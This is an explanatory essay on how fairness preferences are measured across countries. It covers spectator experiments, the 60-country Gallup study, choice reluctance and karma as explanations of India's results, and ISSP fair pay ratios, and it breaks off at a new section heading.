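# Public views of fair pay and algorithmic allocation across countries, and the case for repeating fairness surveys in India

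## What a fairness preference is and how it is measured

A *fairness preference* is a person's view of who ought to get how much. An *elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to reveal that view, whether a question, a rating or a choice. For several decades, economists, sociologists and psychologists have asked the public how employers and governments should divide pay, jobs and services. Researchers use the answers to explain why workers accept some wage gaps and resent others and, more recently, to study how people react when a computer program assigns work.

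In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden ran an experiment with real workers and real payments. Two people completed a small job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short computer tasks. A lottery then assigned $6 to worker A and nothing to worker B. Before the money was paid out, a third person, called a *spectator*, learned what had happened and could move some or all of it from A to B. A spectator divides money between two other people and gains nothing from the choice.

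The spectator's split of the $6 reveals a fairness preference, because the spectator already knows the facts and only has to judge them. The same person's explanation of why some people in their country are rich and others poor is a belief about how the world works, and it can be wrong. Their view on whether the government should tax the rich more heavily is a policy attitude, which draws on both the preference and the belief.

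Surveys often fail to separate people's fairness preferences from their beliefs about why some people are rich. Suppose Meera and Arun would both split the $6 evenly after a lottery, and would both leave A with more if A had done better work. Their fairness preference is the same. But Meera thinks most rich people owe their money to luck and family connections, while Arun thinks they worked harder than everyone else. So Meera wants higher taxes on the rich and Arun doesn't. A pollster who asked only about taxes would wrongly record a difference in their values. The pollster would also miss a real difference between Meera and her neighbour, who thinks every income gap is unfair whatever its cause but would give the same answer on taxes as Meera.

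Support for a tax can also depend on how people expect it to affect work and investment. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Across the World*, asked people whether the rich would work and invest less if the government raised their taxes. Someone who expects a large drop in work and investment may oppose a tax that would otherwise seem fair, so a researcher can't infer a country's fairness preferences from its tax system, or even from its voters' opinions about tax. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same project, reports a 60-country experiment and finds that fairness views and beliefs about the causes of inequality both help to explain policy attitudes.

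### Equality, merit and need

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the right way to divide earnings. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) sets out three common views as formulas. Suppose worker A makes 30 units and worker B makes 10. The market pays $3 for each of A's units and $1 for each of B's, and neither worker can affect the price. Together they earn $100.

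| View | Fair income for a worker | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Half of the total | $50 | $50 |
| Meritocratic | The total × own output ÷ combined output | $75 | $25 |
| Libertarian | Own output × own price | $90 | $10 |

An egalitarian accepts no inequality here. A meritocrat accepts the part that reflects performance but rejects the part that comes from the lucky price. A libertarian, as this literature uses the term, accepts both parts.

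Merit is a looser idea than the formula suggests. Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, define it as reward for effort, contribution, productivity or performance. These can favour different people. For example, a slow worker who tries hard has a claim to reward if merit means effort, but not if it means productivity.

Fehr and Wu also list need among the principles people use. Under this principle, whoever needs more should get a larger share, such as a worker with a sick child to support. The spectator in the $6 experiment learns nothing about either worker's circumstances, so the experiment can't detect a concern for need. A spectator who cares mainly about need would probably split the money evenly and look like an egalitarian.

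All of these principles concern the *outcome*, or who ends up with what. People also judge the *procedure* that produced it. Fehr and Wu describe a fair procedure as consistent, impartial, transparent and respectful, with some opportunity for the people affected to have a say. The two judgements can differ. An honest lottery is a fair way to pick a winner, but a spectator may still think $6 and $0 an unfair result. If the organiser had rigged the draw, many people would object even to an outcome they would otherwise accept. Fehr and Wu consider it an open question how far a good procedure can reconcile people to a bad outcome.

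Allocation by algorithm raises both issues. Suppose a delivery company's software decides which courier gets each order, and one courier earns twice as much in a week as another. Whether that gap is fair is a question about outcomes, and the answer may depend on whether the software rewarded speed, spread the orders evenly or favoured couriers who lived near busy restaurants. But the couriers may also want to know what rule the software follows, whether it treats everyone alike and whether a person will hear their complaints. Software can apply a rule consistently without giving couriers any say. Computer scientists have proposed fairness metrics, which are mathematical conditions that an algorithm's decisions must meet to count as fair between groups. Even if the decisions met such a condition, a courier with no way to appeal could have a grievance.

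### Four ways of asking

Agree-or-disagree items suit large surveys because they take seconds to answer. Almås and colleagues' 2022 review, *Attitudes to inequality*, gives an example in which respondents rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that in their country "the economic differences between the rich and poor are unfair". Researchers use the same format to ask about beliefs, such as whether a main reason for the gap is that the rich "have worked harder in life", and about policy, such as whether the government should reduce the gap. However, agreement with the unfairness item does not distinguish an egalitarian from a meritocrat who thinks the rich were lucky. The answers are also only weakly related to actual choices. In the $6 experiment, Almås and colleagues asked spectators how far they agreed that society should aim to equalize incomes. Those who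 had left more inequality between the two workers agreed less, but their choices accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the answers. Part of this weakness is probably noise, since each spectator made just one choice, and part is to be expected if beliefs also shape the answers.

A "should earn" question asks for an amount of money: "How much do you think a doctor should earn? And an unskilled factory worker?" If a respondent answers 60,000 for the doctor and 20,000 for the worker, the *fair pay ratio* is 3. The ratio has no currency, so it is useful for comparing countries. Many surveys also ask what respondents think each job does earn, so that researchers can separate preferences about pay from beliefs about current pay. The ratio doesn't show why respondents chose their answers. They may think doctors deserve more for their long training, their skill or the good they do,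 or they may simply start from what doctors already get and adjust it a little. Views of fair pay also differ within countries as well as between them, as Bechert and Osberg (2026) point out in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, so national averages hide some of the variation.

Vignettes come closer to showing the reasons behind people's judgments. A vignette is a short description of a hypothetical person or situation, and in a factorial survey the researcher varies several of its characteristics at random. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, showed respondents two people at a time. One might be a woman of 35 with a university degree who works 40 hours a week and earns $2,700 a month, the other a man of 55 who left high school early, works 20 hours and earns $5,900. Respondents moved a slider to divide the pair's combined earnings fairly. The survey varied six characteristics (gender,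 age, education, parents' education, hours and earnings), which gave 720 possible people and 258,840 possible pairs. Because the characteristics vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much weight respondents give to each, including ones they might not admit to if asked directly. Respondents may choose whatever looks generous, since their answers have no real consequences. Hufe and Weishaar tested this by telling some respondents that their choice might set a real person's pay for a month, and the answers hardly changed. That is reassuring, although all the respondents were American. Vignettes also can't show the effect of any characteristic the researcher left out.

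Spectators in the experiment divide real money between two workers. In the lottery version, they read that "Worker A won the lottery and earned 6 USD for the assignment" and then pick one of seven divisions, from $6 and $0 to $0 and $6. Researchers score the result as *inequality acceptance*, the gap between the two final payments divided by their total. Leaving $6 and $0 in place scores 1, a split of $4 and $2 scores 0.33, and equal shares score 0. Other spectators see a version in which the more productive worker earned the $6, or one in which a lottery decided but each dollar given to Worker B takes two from Worker A. Almås and colleagues designed the experiment to keep other considerations out, so the workers did not know the payment in advance and never learned who had won, and the spectators did not know the workers' nationality.

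A small model shows why this design isolates a preference. Let *m* be the share of the money that a spectator thinks B ought to have, *y* the share the spectator gives B, *β* the weight the spectator puts on fairness and *c* the cost of moving money. Almås and colleagues assume that the spectator chooses *y* to maximize −(*β*/2)(*y* − *m*)² − *cy*. Unless the cost is so high that the spectator gives B nothing, the best choice is *y* = *m* − *c*/*β*. When moving money is free, *c* is zero and *y* equals *m*, so the spectator gives B the share he or she thinks fair. When moving money is costly, the shortfall below *m* indicates how much the spectator cares about waste.

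Each spectator sees only one version, however, so the researchers can't label any individual a meritocrat. They compare groups instead. If 70 per cent of one group give more to the productive worker and 30 per cent of another group give more to the lottery winner, they put the share of meritocrats at 40 per cent. Egalitarians are the spectators who divide equally even when one worker did better. Libertarians are those who leave the lottery winner with everything. This label is the least reliable, because such a spectator might respect property on principle or might just dislike changing an existing division. Almås and colleagues accept a referee's point that "libertarian" here means regarding the existing distribution as fair.

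A choice about two strangers may not fully carry over to ordinary life. Fehr and Wu stress that people usually have a stake in the outcome, and that a person who rewards merit as a spectator may drop the principle when it costs them money. They add that a tax system distributes income among millions of people rather than two, and that it is often unclear whom people compare themselves with.

### The WEIRD critique

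The results from all four instruments depend on who answers. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argued that behavioural scientists had based general claims about humans on a narrow and unusual group, people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited a count of articles in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96 per cent of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries with about 12 per cent of the world's population. Many of the subjects were undergraduates taking psychology courses.

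Henrich and colleagues showed that people's behaviour varies across societies in areas including fairness, so a narrow sample can mislead. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. Students in industrialised countries typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, which some researchers had taken as a sign of an evolved, universal sense of fairness. Anthropologists and economists then ran this and similar games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In several of them, people made low offers and the other player accepted. In the Dictator Game, where the second player cannot reject the offer, adults in the United States gave more on average than people in any of the small-scale societies compared, and nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of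 Bolivia. Henrich and colleagues suggested that the student results reflected local norms for dealing with money and strangers, which had developed alongside markets.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, accepted the criticism of the samples but doubted that the games had uncovered deep moral differences. In the games, a researcher gives players money to share with a stranger, which never happens in real life, and the players have to guess whose money it is. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt in groups, made generous offers, perhaps because they saw the money as joint property. The Tsimane, who grow food on their own, may have seen the money as theirs to keep. Two peoples with the same sense of fairness could therefore play differently. Baumard and Sperber proposed telling players where the money came from and what their relationship to one another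 was.

The $6 experiment partly addresses this, since the spectator knows how the money arose and has no claim to it. But a lottery, or a job on an American website, may still mean different things to a clerk in Oslo and a farmer in Bihar. Researchers need evidence of measurement equivalence (that a question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in both places) before they conclude that a gap in scores reflects different values.

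Psychology still samples mostly Western participants, and this has barely changed in a decade. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, counted 69 samples in studies published in *Psychological Science* in the first three months of 2023. Only 9 per cent came from non-Western countries, compared with 10 per cent in 2014. Adding countries is not enough, because highly educated people in non-Western countries tend to resemble Western respondents, and a questionnaire in English reaches mostly them. A survey of English-speaking graduates in Delhi could produce answers similar to Western ones and miss the views of most Indians.

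## Luck, merit and redistribution in 60 countries

The $6 experiment began as a comparison of two rich countries, and its designers later ran a shorter version in 60 countries. Spectators in India let lottery winners keep more of the money than spectators almost anywhere else did, and treated those winners much like workers who had earned the money by being more productive. This could mean that Indians view fairness differently, that many of them preferred not to interfere, or that luck means something different to them.

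### Americans and Norwegians

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared the United States and Norway because income gaps are much wider in the United States and Norway's welfare state is generous even by European standards. If fairness preferences contribute to these differences, Americans should leave more inequality in place than Norwegians when both judge the same two workers.

Americans left more inequality than Norwegians in all three versions of the experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans left an average inequality of about 0.36 when a lottery decided who got the $6, and about 0.56 when the more productive worker had earned it. The Norwegian average rose by about 0.15 when productivity replaced the lottery.

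The cost of redistributing money had no significant effect on American spectators and only a weak one on Norwegians, although economists have often used this cost to explain why people tolerate inequality. In their explanation, people accept gaps because closing them makes society poorer.

Almås and colleagues found that the United States and Norway also had similar shares of meritocrats. The main difference was that the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. This goes against the common picture of America as unusually meritocratic. The researchers think people often confuse meritocratic and libertarian views, and that some institutions with a reputation for rewarding merit also reward luck. For example, a company might pay its sales staff by commission but assign sales districts at random.

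### The worldwide version

In 2018 the same three economists and Erik Sørensen included the experiment in the Gallup World Poll, an international opinion survey. Almås and colleagues surveyed about 65,800 people, with at least 1,000 in each country, about 3,000 in India and more than 3,600 in China. The samples represented each country's population, not only its English-speaking graduates. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study, *Fairness Across the World*, in September 2026.

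The researchers again hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used the same pool for every country. They randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions: luck (the lottery), merit (the more productive worker earned the $6) or costly redistribution. Every spectator's decision set the pay of one real pair of workers. The researchers adjusted the amounts for prices in each country, so that $6 was worth roughly as much to a spectator in India as to one in Norway.

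Spectators had fewer options than in the earlier study. They could leave the money as it was or redistribute it, and those who redistributed chose either a split of $4.50 and $1.50 or $3 each. The inequality score is again |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*) for final payments *a* and *b*, so a split of $4.50 and $1.50 scores 3/6, or 0.5. In the costly version, taking $2.40 from A gave B only $1.20, so the middle option was $3.60 and $1.20, which scores 2.40/4.80, also 0.5. The equal option was $2 each. The three choices therefore score 1, 0.5 and 0 in every version, and the lost money doesn't by itself affect the score.

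People around the world cared much more about where inequality came from than about the cost of removing it. In an early analysis, Almås and colleagues found that merit raised the average score by 0.26 and cost raised it by 0.05. *A global geography of justice*, an article about the 2025 working paper in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives average scores of 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for merit and 0.417 for costly redistribution, which makes the merit effect somewhat larger, at 0.31. On either figure, merit mattered at least five times as much as cost. Cost had a clear effect in only about a third of the countries.

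Personal characteristics made very little difference to the average score. Women left 0.013 less inequality than men, and city dwellers left 0.011 less than people in the countryside. People with a university education did not differ significantly from those with little schooling. But these averages combine all three versions of the experiment, so they can hide differences in how groups respond to each version. Within countries, richer people are more meritocratic. If they leave less inequality than poor people after a lottery and more when productivity decides, the two differences cancel out in the average. A survey of well-off people in Indian cities could therefore measure overall acceptance of inequality fairly accurately and still overstate how much Indians care about merit.

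### Rich countries and merit

Countries differed most in the luck version. Spectators outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, accepted more inequality from luck than spectators inside it, but less inequality from productivity. Almås and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its national income per person. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the 2026 paper, the merit-based view is also most common in countries that are democratic, more equal and more individualistic.

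It isn't clear what causes this. Voters who believe in merit may support institutions that reward it, and those institutions may help the economy grow. Or people who grow up with exams and performance pay may come to see them as fair. Almås and colleagues leave both possibilities open, though they review some evidence that experience can change people's views. In an American trial, researchers randomly assigned children aged three and four to a full-time preschool, a parenting programme or neither. More than two years later, the preschool group was more egalitarian than the children who got neither. A study of young Kenyan women found some evidence that doing better at school made them more meritocratic. In Norway, most fifth graders are egalitarians, but from the seventh grade on most children are meritocrats.

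If schooling and work can change fairness views within one country, a national average reflects the country's institutions at the time of the survey as well as any deeper features of its culture. Indians' answers in 2038 may therefore differ from those given in 2018.

### India's unusual pattern

The table shows where six countries rank in the 2020 analysis by Almås and colleagues. In the first three columns of ranks, rank 1 is the country whose spectators left the least inequality and rank 60 the most. In the last column, rank 1 is the country where it mattered least whether inequality came from luck or merit.

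| Country | Luck | Merit | Costly redistribution | Difference between luck and merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 1 | 57 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 26 | 50 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 29 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 58 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 59 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 | 2 |

India made the least distinction between luck and merit of all 60 countries. Bangladesh and China made almost as little, but spectators in the three countries chose differently. Bangladeshi spectators took a lot away from productive workers, while Chinese spectators left the winner's money alone in every version. Indian spectators also left the winner's money alone after a lottery, but when productivity had decided the winner, they took away about as much as spectators in an average country.

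Small differences in rank mean little. If a third of the Indian sample heard each version, the margin of error on each Indian average is at most about 0.03, and for a country with 1,000 respondents it is about 0.05. These figures assume simple random sampling, so the true margins are probably wider. India and Vietnam could easily swap places in the luck column. India's rank of 36 for merit could move quite far in either direction, because countries in the middle of a ranking tend to have similar scores.

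To calculate the shares of the three fairness views, let *Q* be the share of spectators who leave the lottery winner ahead, and *P* the share who leave the more productive worker ahead. Then:

- libertarians = *Q*
- egalitarians = 1 − *P*
- meritocrats = *P* − *Q*

The method relies on random assignment, which makes the groups alike on average. It also assumes that hardly anyone would accept a gap caused by a lottery but reject one caused by a difference in productivity.

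India has few meritocrats by this method because *P* and *Q* are close. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, so most Indian spectators must count as libertarians or egalitarians. According to AlphaGalileo's press release, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck, which would make libertarians the largest group in both countries.

The shares depend on how researchers classify people who split the money $4.50 to $1.50 after a lottery. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 50 per cent of people worldwide are meritocrats, 30 per cent are egalitarians and just under 20 per cent are libertarians. The formula above gives a higher libertarian share. No spectator can score above 1, so an average of 0.366 after a lottery means that at least 36.6 per cent of spectators left the winner ahead, and by the formula at least that many are libertarians. The newspaper's figure makes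 sense only if it counts as libertarians just those who left the winner with everything, and counts the rest as meritocrats. A stricter count might also explain why the newspaper reports that 35 to 40 per cent accept luck in China and parts of East Asia, while the press release describes a majority. India's position near the top for accepting luck doesn't depend on this classification, because it comes from the average scores.

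### People who leave any division alone

The libertarian share also includes anyone who leaves $6 and $0 in place for some other reason. Some people, for example, may not want the responsibility of deciding what two strangers earn.

Suppose the true shares in a country are 25 per cent egalitarian, 50 per cent meritocratic and 25 per cent libertarian, and that 30 per cent of each group will leave any division alone. After a lottery, the egalitarians and meritocrats who are willing to act make up 70 per cent of 75, or 52.5 per cent. They equalise, and the other 47.5 per cent leave the winner ahead. When productivity decides, only the egalitarians who are willing to act equalise. They are 70 per cent of 25, or 17.5 per cent, so 82.5 per cent leave the productive worker ahead. The formulas then give these results:

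| View | True share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 25% | 17.5% |
| Meritocratic | 50% | 35% |
| Libertarian | 25% | 47.5% |

Libertarians look like the largest group, though they are only a quarter of the population. If 30 per cent of people in one country avoid intervening and almost nobody does in another, a researcher would find a large difference in fairness preferences even if people in both countries held the same views.

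Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, looked for this reluctance in China. They asked 337 students from elite Chinese universities and 233 from elite French ones to divide 12 pieces of money between two workers. Half the students started from a division of 12 and 0, as in the original experiment, and the other half from 7 and 5. Students who want the winner to have much more should move money towards the winner if they start from 7 and 5, while those who are reluctant to interfere should leave whichever division they are given unchanged.

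Belguise and colleagues report that the Chinese students left the starting division in place in 34 per cent of their decisions, compared with 16 per cent for the French. Very few students in either country seem to have wanted one worker to have everything. In the lottery scenario, 21 per cent of all the students kept a division of 12 and 0 when they started with it, but only 3 per cent moved to it when they started with 7 and 5.

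The next table gives the average number of pieces that the loser received. In the obstacle scenario, the winner did better work, but only after the researchers arbitrarily put an obstacle in the loser's way.

| Scenario | French, from 12–0 | French, from 7–5 | Chinese, from 12–0 | Chinese, from 7–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 4.05 | 5.38 | 3.49 | 4.67 |
| Better performance | 3.62 | 4.75 | 3.35 | 4.58 |
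| Better performance after an obstacle | 5.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 | 5.12 |

In the lottery and performance scenarios, changing the starting point moved the averages by more than one piece, far more than the difference between the two scenarios in either country. This is a problem for any study that uses only one starting point, as the 60-country experiment did.

In the full sample, the French gave the loser about half a piece more after a lottery than after a fair contest. The Chinese gave only 0.12 of a piece more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Belguise and colleagues dropped every decision that kept the starting division, the Chinese difference rose to 0.39 and became statistically significant. They conclude that the Chinese students were meritocratic once their reluctance to change the division was set aside. This is too generous in one respect, because the French difference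 also rose, to 0.83. Even the Chinese students who were willing to change the division distinguished luck from merit less than half as much as the French did.

Dropping those decisions also leaves an unusual group, because if Chinese students find it harder to change a division, the ones who do may be those who most dislike inequality. Among students who did change the division, the French and Chinese gave the lottery loser about the same number of pieces when it started at 12 and 0. When it started at 7 and 5, the Chinese gave about 1.3 fewer. Most of the French students who changed it chose an equal split, while the Chinese more often widened the gap. So the difference between the two countries probably comes partly from reluctance to change a division and partly from real preferences. Belguise and colleagues also cite earlier work that points to real preferences, including an experiment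 in which Chinese citizens became less willing to redistribute after reading stories of people getting rich through lucky opportunities.

The comparison was also flawed because the French students had to click on the slider before they could continue, while the Chinese students, for technical reasons, did not. Belguise and colleagues acknowledge that this might have made the French more likely to act. But it can't explain differences among the Chinese students, who all used the same version. Children of small-business owners were about 20 percentage points less likely than children of farmers to leave the division unchanged. Among those who did change it, the two groups gave the loser about the same amount. This is the best evidence in the study that reluctance to act is separate from a preference for inequality.

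The obstacle scenario is also evidence against the libertarian reading. A person who thinks every source of inequality is fair has no reason to give the loser more when the contest was rigged, but the Chinese students did, and they gave the loser more than after a lottery, too. A lottery is an odd test of whether people accept unearned advantages, because it gives both workers the same chance. Someone could accept its result and still think it wrong that some children inherit a business while others inherit debt. The 60-country experiment included only the lottery, so an Indian spectator who let the winner keep $6 may be less tolerant of advantages that come from caste or family.

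### Could reluctance explain India?

The Belguise study had no Indian participants and mentions India only as the other country, besides China, where people redistributed about as much from productive workers as from lucky ones. One explanation it suggests for China is that people with little say in politics are uncomfortable making decisions for others. This fits India poorly because India has competitive elections. Its other suggestion, that collectivist cultures place less value on individual choice, may apply to India, but the study can't test it there.

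The form of the Gallup question could discourage redistribution in any country. Spectators first heard the option to leave the money as it was, and only those who wanted to redistribute then chose an amount. Belguise and colleagues cite work by Telle and Tjøtta, who found that fewer people redistribute when the option of doing nothing is more prominent. If Indians are more sensitive to this than Norwegians, this form of question would widen the gap between the two countries.

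Still, reluctance that is equally common among people of all views can't explain how India differs from an ordinary country. In the worked example, it cut the egalitarian and meritocratic shares by the same proportion, so meritocrats remained twice as common as egalitarians. India has few meritocrats, but its middling rank for merit suggests an ordinary number of egalitarians.

Reluctance would also have to be implausibly common. In a country with the world's average scores, about 0.37 for luck and 0.68 for merit, the difference is 0.31. If a share *r* of its people refuse to change anything, the difference shrinks to 0.31 × (1 − *r*). Belguise and colleagues put the Chinese difference in the 60-country data at roughly 0.02, and India ranked below China in the 2020 analysis. For the difference to shrink to 0.02, about 94 per cent of people would have to refuse. The country's merit score would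 then be about 0.98, probably the highest in the world, whereas India's ranked 36th.

Reluctance to step in could explain India's results if it were concentrated among meritocrats. Suppose the population is again 25 per cent egalitarian, 50 per cent meritocratic and 25 per cent libertarian, but only the meritocrats are reluctant, and 90 per cent of them leave the lottery result alone. Their reluctance makes no difference when productivity decides, because they already accept that result. So 75 per cent of people leave the productive worker ahead and 70 per cent leave the lottery winner ahead. The measured shares are then 25 per cent egalitarian, 5 per cent meritocratic and 70 per cent libertarian, which is close to India's. This is conceivable, since egalitarians may feel strongly enough about equality to step in, while a meritocrat might think a $6 lottery between strangers is not worth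 correcting.

Researchers could give some Indian spectators a starting division of 7 and 5 to distinguish reluctant meritocrats from people who want the winner to have much more. After a lottery, reluctant meritocrats would leave the division unchanged, while the others would move money towards the winner.

Careless answering is a weaker explanation. People who chose at random whether to redistribute the money, and then at random between the two amounts, would have an average score of 0.625 in every version, so their answers would show no difference between luck and merit, as in India. But only a very large number of such people could hide a normal difference, and *Fairness Across the World* offers no sign that most of the Indian sample answered this way. It is more plausible that some respondents understood that one worker had $6 and the other had nothing but paid little attention to the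 reason.

### Karma and deserved luck

Karma is the idea, found in Hinduism, Buddhism and other traditions, that good and bad deeds bring matching fortune in this life or a later one. A spectator who believes this might think a lottery winner had earned the $6 by past conduct, and so not redistribute it. That reason is meritocratic, but the researchers would count the spectator as a libertarian. The difference between India and Norway would then lie in beliefs about how the world works, as it did for Meera and Arun, who agreed about fairness but disagreed about why people are rich.

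In surveys in India, Singapore and the United States, people who believe more strongly in karma are more inclined to see social inequality as legitimate. On average, Indians believe in karma more strongly than Americans do.

Experiments on giving make the explanation less convincing, though. People reminded of karma tend to become more generous to strangers in financial trouble, but the effect is reliable only when the stranger is not to blame for being in need. A worker who loses a lottery is also blameless, so a reminder of karma might lead spectators to give that worker more. Karma can give people a reason to do good now, as well as an explanation of why someone is suffering.

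These experiments also differ from the $6 decision. Participants in the giving experiments divided an imaginary sum, sometimes between themselves and someone in need. A person might give to a poor stranger to earn merit but feel no need to correct the result of a lottery. The Indian participants were Hindus who could complete an online survey in English, a much narrower group than Gallup's sample.

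The ranking of countries doesn't match belief in karma very well. Pakistan, Algeria and Uganda, where most people are Muslim or Christian, came 55th, 56th and 57th for luck in the analysis by Almås and colleagues, just below India. Among countries with Buddhist majorities, Cambodia was 53rd, but Sri Lanka was 29th and Thailand 31st. Belief in karma therefore can't be the general reason why people accept inequality from luck. It might still matter in India and not in Algeria, but an explanation that covers only India needs evidence from India.

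The Gallup data may help test whether karma accounts for the Indian result. If it does, Hindus in the sample should be more willing than Indian Muslims and Christians to let the lottery winner keep the money, after controlling for income, education and region. Almås told AlphaGalileo that the group plans to study how preferences about redistribution relate to religious belief. A more direct test would ask each spectator whether the winner *deserved* to win. If Indians who let the winner keep the $6 mostly say yes, they are applying a rule about merit. The libertarian label fits if they mostly say that the winner was just lucky but may keep the money anyway.

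## What people say different jobs should pay

The $6 experiment concerns two strangers and one short task. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which runs a shared questionnaire in many countries every year, asks what people in real occupations, such as a company chairman or a factory worker, ought to earn. Indians accepted a wide pay gap between such jobs, as they did when they let lottery winners keep the money. But their answers may partly reflect what they think these jobs already pay.

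### From rupees to a ratio

The ISSP ran surveys on inequality in 1987, 1992, 1999, 2009 and 2019. Respondents first estimate what people in certain jobs earn now. The list always includes a shop assistant, a family doctor, the chairman of a large national company, an unskilled factory worker and a cabinet minister. An earlier questionnaire, archived at GESIS, a German social science institute, includes the line "your best guess will be close enough". On a separate page, respondents then write how much people in each job should earn.

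Suppose a respondent in Pune writes these monthly figures:

| Job | Does earn | Should earn |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of a large national company | ₹600,000 | ₹200,000 |
| Unskilled factory worker | ₹15,000 | ₹25,000 |

Her perceived pay ratio is 600,000 ÷ 15,000, or 40. Her fair pay ratio is 200,000 ÷ 25,000, or 8. She never sees either number, because researchers work them out afterwards.

Bechert and Osberg calculated fair pay ratios from the 2019 survey answers of 51,582 people in 34 countries. They treat the chairman as the company's chief executive. The table ranks each country's respondents from the lowest ratio to the highest. The 80th percentile, for example, is the ratio that 80 per cent of respondents did not exceed.

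| Country | 25th percentile | Median | 75th | 80th | 90th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| Germany | 3.2 | 5.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 400.0 |
| United States | 2.9 | 6.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 333.3 |
| India | 5.0 | 8.0 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 |

The median Indian respondent thought a chairman should earn eight times as much as a factory worker. Only Taiwan, Thailand, South Africa and Japan had higher medians, and Chile's was the same as India's. With about 1,600 Indian respondents, the margin of error on the median ratio is roughly 0.5 either way, or more if the sample was not simple random. Indians also favoured a wide gap between cabinet ministers and factory workers, with a median ratio of 6.7, compared with 3.2 in the median country. For doctors, India was closer to the median country, at 3.6 compared with 2.8.

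These ratios are all far below the actual ratio in American business. Bechert and Osberg estimate that the median chief executive of a listed American company received about 370 times a production worker's pay in 2024.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Bechert and Osberg wanted to know how much of the disagreement among all these people comes from differences between countries. Let *x* be one respondent's fair pay ratio, *c* the average ratio in that person's country and *m* the average over everyone. Adding up over all respondents:

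Σ(*x* − *m*)² = Σ(*x* − *c*)² + Σ(*c* − *m*)²

The left side is the total variation. The first term on the right measures how far people differ from others in their own country, and the second measures how far the national averages differ from the global one. Bechert and Osberg divide every term by the squared global average, which leaves the shares unchanged. They find that 4.9 per cent of the variation lies between countries and 95.1 per cent within them. Without Taiwan, where answers about chairmen's pay were unusually high, the share between countries falls to 3.2 per cent. Within countries, the fifth of respondents with the highest ratios account for 86.3 per cent of the variation.

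They conclude that most people almost everywhere hold similar, fairly egalitarian views, and that national averages differ because of an inegalitarian minority. Bechert and Osberg (2023), in *A few people make all the difference*, had already argued this for seven countries, not including India. The medians for the United States and Norway, for example, are about four points apart, but their 90th percentiles are 50 and 5.

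The 4.9 per cent figure is weak evidence that majorities agree, however, because squaring gives extreme answers so much weight. Suppose two countries have ten people each. In the first, nine people give a ratio of 2 and one gives 200. In the second, nine give 8 and one gives 200. Almost everyone in the second country accepts a ratio four times as high as in the first, yet only 0.2 per cent of the variation lies between them. Taking logarithms first, which shrinks the extreme answers, raises that share to more than 20 per cent.

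Some extreme answers are probably mistakes. The Swiss question was about monthly pay, but GESIS (2022) notes that some people gave a yearly figure for the chairman, and that staff made typing errors they could not reliably tell apart from the yearly figures. The archive left the numbers unchanged. In FORS's *Q3b Should earn*, a page from the Swiss data archive, the 2,947 valid answers range from 1,500 to 10,000,000 francs, with a standard deviation of about 313,000. A single answer of 10 million is enough to produce a third of the variance. Bechert and Osberg removed ratios above 10,000, but that answer would pass their test if the same person thought a factory worker should earn 5,000 francs, because the ratio would be 2,000.

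### India's majority

The percentiles are better evidence, since one extreme answer hardly affects them. They support Bechert and Osberg's claim for many countries. In half of the 34 countries, the median lies between 3.4 and 5.3.

An inegalitarian minority can't account for the difference between India and Norway, which runs through nearly the whole population. India's 25th percentile is 5.0, the same as Norway's 90th, so about three quarters of Indians gave a ratio of at least 5, while about nine tenths of Norwegians gave 5 or less. Taiwan, Thailand, South Africa and Japan also have 25th percentiles of 5 or more. None of the seven countries in the 2023 article had a 25th percentile above 3.2, so the claim that a minority explains the differences may have looked more general than it was.

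Indians gave higher ratios than Americans at the 25th percentile and the median. The two countries were level at the 80th percentile, and Americans gave far higher ratios above it. The average American ratio is therefore probably higher than the Indian one, even though the typical Indian accepts more inequality. Bechert and Osberg are right to distrust averages, though in India's case the average hides a difference among the majority of respondents.

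They also tested for a break at the 80th percentile and found that ratios climb significantly faster above it. But the same is true of any ordered set of numbers with a long upper tail, including incomes and city sizes, so the test can't establish that a separate group exists. In India, one smooth curve describes the upper half of the answers well. If the logarithm of the ratio followed a bell curve centred on a ratio of 8, with a standard deviation of 1.05, the 80th, 90th and 99th percentiles would be 19.4, 30.7 and 92. The reported figures are 20.0, 30.4 and 100, which show no sign of a distinct inegalitarian minority.

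Bechert and Osberg could reply that ratios of 2 and 8 are both small compared with 370. That is a fair point about whether the public supports current executive pay. It is less convincing on whether countries differ in their fairness preferences, because at the American production worker's wage of $43,750, a chief executive would earn $87,500 at a ratio of 2 and $350,000 at a ratio of 8.

### Starting from what people think jobs pay

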